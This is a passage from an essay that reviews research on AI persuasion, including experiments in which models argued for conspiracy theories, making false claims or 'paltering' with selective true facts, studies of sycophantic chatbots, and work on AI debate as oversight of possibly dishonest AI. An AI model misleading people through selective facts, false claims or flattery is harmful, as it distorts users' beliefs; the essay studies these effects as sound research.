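| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
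|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the false side did about as well as the true one. GPT-4o's standard safeguards rarely stopped it from arguing for the theory, which it did in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. People also liked the model better when it argued for the theory, rating it as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed.

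Unlike the other three models in the last experiment, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory and argued for it only about a fifth of the time, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Developers can evidently build a capable model that won't argue for such a theory, but most hadn't done so by early 2026.

The most useful result for anyone designing an AI system is that the accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for a theory by nearly two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one about the same. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't make the case for the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Where it did make the case, it had 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the model's refusals. By these figures, though, weaker arguments reduced the effect from 11.9 points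 to 7.6, and refusals reduced it from there to 4.6, so weaker arguments accounted for somewhat more of the reduction. The split is rough, because the model may have refused mostly on the least plausible theories.

The remaining 7.6 points come close to measuring the ten-trial problem. About 94% of the model's claims in that condition were not rated false, yet the model led people towards theories that were nearly all false by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", and distinguish the *local* truth of each claim from the *global* truth of the conclusion. A fact-checker who goes through such an answer line by line will find little to correct, so models need to be instructed to include the strongest evidence against the conclusion as well as to be accurate.

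After the conversation, people the model had persuaded of a theory learned that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Correction also reversed the effect in the later experiments. This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately and from the people who had arranged the deception. Outside a laboratory, people are unlikely to receive such a correction, and rebutting false claims would be less effective against an argument built from true ones.

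The true side did have two advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory cut the share who would post publicly in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguing for one raised that share by no more than nine points with any model. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately come to suspect.

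All the participants started out unsure, which made the two directions comparable but means the experiments can't show how easily AI would convert a firm sceptic.

### Why people also dismiss AI

Other studies find that people dismiss AI when it disagrees with them. IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments in which people whose expectations had been met tended to dismiss AI suggestions that contradicted them, often assuming the AI was malfunctioning. When events had surprised them, people instead stopped trying to solve the problem on their own.

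In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims. Participants who did not already accept the scientific consensus, and so had the most to learn, found its answers less credible. This is a correlation, and people who accept the consensus may be more inclined to trust any source that sounds expert.

Both sets of findings can be true, partly because the studies measure different things. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes a belief *switch*, in which someone abandons their position, from a belief *shift*, in which they only become more or less sure of it. Someone who goes from 80% to 65% sure of a conspiracy theory would count as rejecting the AI's conclusion on a yes-or-no question, but as moving 15 points on Costello's scale. Even in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with expert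 persuaders, just over half of the people who initially opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to the AI.

What the AI provides also matters. A suggestion that contradicts someone's expectations without an explanation gives them no reason to change their mind, and it may be sensible for them to assume the AI has malfunctioned. Thirty-seven claims in fifteen minutes are harder to dismiss. People who start out unsure, as Costello's participants did, also have less to defend than people who have just seen their expectations confirmed.

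The conversation itself also seems to lower people's resistance. In experiments described in Tomaino (2026), *From People to Prompts*, an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing other people's minds but see no point in trying with an AI. Arguing back makes people think of reasons for their own view, so those who don't are easier to persuade. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that it could be persuaded, and it disappeared when people read a message they couldn't answer. The conspiracy follow-up that PsyPost describes found that the conversations worked whether the AI was presented as an AI or a person, so how much the label matters may depend on the subject.

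A contestable answer can help catch the system's mistakes. If Tomaino is right, it also gives readers a reason to think of objections, provided they believe an objection could change the answer.

Stanford (2026) reports that chatbots giving advice on personal conflicts were overly agreeable, and that users came away more convinced they were right and preferred the agreeable versions. On contested questions, a system could therefore raise its ratings by making people more confident in what they already believe.

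### Two advocates before a judge

Courts deal with one-sided advocates by hearing one for each side. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed doing the same with AI through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, usually a person, decides between them. They hoped debate would let people supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer the researchers assign it and the judge can ask questions.

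Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared one advocate with two in a study of 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played all the advocates and could draw on reference sources. Each session had three rounds, and there were 448 sessions of each kind.

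| | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People with mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream participants were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups, so the smaller gap does not show that debate works less well on sceptics. The difference between the groups was also not significant. Consultancy seems to have lowered the accuracy of mainstream participants but not of sceptics.

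People's confidence was better calibrated after a debate (Brier score 0.231) than after consultancy, where they heard only one advocate (0.335). Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after a debate and clearly worse after consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked about less familiar subjects, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and lost interest. Each person judged one question. Among the 92 who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a single adviser, it barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

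The debate group's gain looks more impressive than it is because the group started ten points behind. On a question with two options, a group that starts below 50% could improve somewhat by luck. The difference between the final scores, 53 right out of 92 and 39 out of 80, could easily be chance.

How people changed their answers is better evidence. After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only four went the other way. After consultancy, which has a single advocate, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy didn't make people more accurate, but their confidence rose from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than after debate.

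### The adviser who was wrong half the time

Both studies assigned the single adviser the wrong side half the time. Such an adviser is bound to do badly, and few people would use a chatbot that was wrong that often. The results show that two advocates beat one unreliable advocate, which is a much weaker claim than saying they beat one honest adviser.

Rahman's figures allow a rough test of how much this matters. When the single adviser was arguing for the truth, people ended up right in 183 of 218 sessions, or 84%. When it was arguing for a falsehood, they were right in 86 of 230, or 37%. If those rates held for an adviser who was right with frequency *p*, then

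accuracy with one adviser = *p* × 84% + (1 − *p*) × 37%.

This equals debate's 70% when *p* is about 0.7. With an adviser who was right 95% of the time, people would reach about 82%. The rates would probably change, because people who knew their adviser was usually right would defer to it more, even when it was wrong. But the calculation suggests debate is better only when the adviser is wrong fairly often.

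Even that comparison unfairly favors debate, because the single adviser was still an advocate. Neither study included an honest adviser, which would present the evidence on both sides, say which it found stronger, and admit what it didn't know. The closest was Si and colleagues' pair of opposing texts, which came without a verdict. Carro and colleagues also mention a 2024 study by Shi and colleagues, in which debates between several AI personas changed people's beliefs no more than ordinary search results did, but had a protective effect on people especially prone to bias.

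Supporters of debate can fairly reply that they designed it for situations in which nobody knows whether the AI is honest, and that a coin toss is a reasonable stand-in for an adviser whose aims are unknown. Recommending an honest adviser assumes that this problem has been solved. An opponent also has a reason to look for whatever the first advocate left out, while even an honest adviser working alone might never look. In the guideline example, a second system assigned to defend the panel might well have found, as the doctor did, that the calculation used the trial only once.

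The reply is stronger for supervising AI than for answering the public's questions. It also depends on one of the two advocates having the right answer. If neither does, a reader can follow the whole debate, choose the more persuasive advocate, and still be wrong. For example, the effect of moderate drinking on lifespan depends on the amount and the drinker's age, so an advocate for "it shortens life" and another for "it lengthens life" would both be oversimplifying.

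A fair trial would add a third group to these experiments, who would talk to a single adviser that had to present both sides, then give a verdict and state its confidence. The researchers would vary how often the verdict was right, say 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, and match the debate's word count, because length alone persuades people. I expect the single adviser to do better than the debate at 95%, but at 60% either could do better.

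### Debate when the evidence is lopsided

A debate also gives both sides equal time, so it could create false balance on a question such as whether the MMR vaccine causes autism.

Rahman's results suggest when this would do harm. Of the mainstream participants who began with the right answer, about 13% abandoned it after a debate. Of those who began with the wrong one, about 43% adopted the right one. If a share *q* of readers start out right, debate changes accuracy by

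43% × (1 − *q*) − 13% × *q*,

which is zero when *q* is about three-quarters. Debate therefore helps when many people are wrong and does damage when nearly everyone is right. If 90% of readers began with the right answer, they would lose seven or eight points on balance. On vaccines and autism, where KFF found that about a quarter of Americans lean towards the false claim, the gains and losses would roughly cancel. The losses might be smaller in practice, because an advocate for a thoroughly refuted claim has less to work with than one arguing about cloth masks. But Costello's experiments, in which AI argued for false theories about as effectively as against them, are a reason not to count on that.

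Debaters can at least answer each other, unlike the economists in Koehler's study. The advocate for the vaccine can point out that nearly all specialists agree and explain what is wrong with the other side's studies. Rebuttal worked best in Schmid and colleagues' mock television discussions. A system could also state the weight of the evidence before the debate begins, although Koehler's results suggest that this would only reduce the problem.

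Two systems could also debate in private before a judge, with the reader seeing only the answer the judge accepts. AI judges would be the cheapest, but Carro and colleagues found them inconsistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Human judges did better in groups. When the researchers combined individual answers into three-person votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A developer couldn't convene three people for every question, but could do so for the few hundred contested questions that users ask most.

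The simplest safeguard is to let the AI systems choose which answer to defend, as some debate experiments have done. If several independent systems read the evidence on vaccines and autism and none will argue for a link, the reader should get a verdict with its reasons instead of a debate. If they split over moderate drinking, the disagreement is real and worth showing. This safeguard depends on the systems being independent enough to disagree when they should, and models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.
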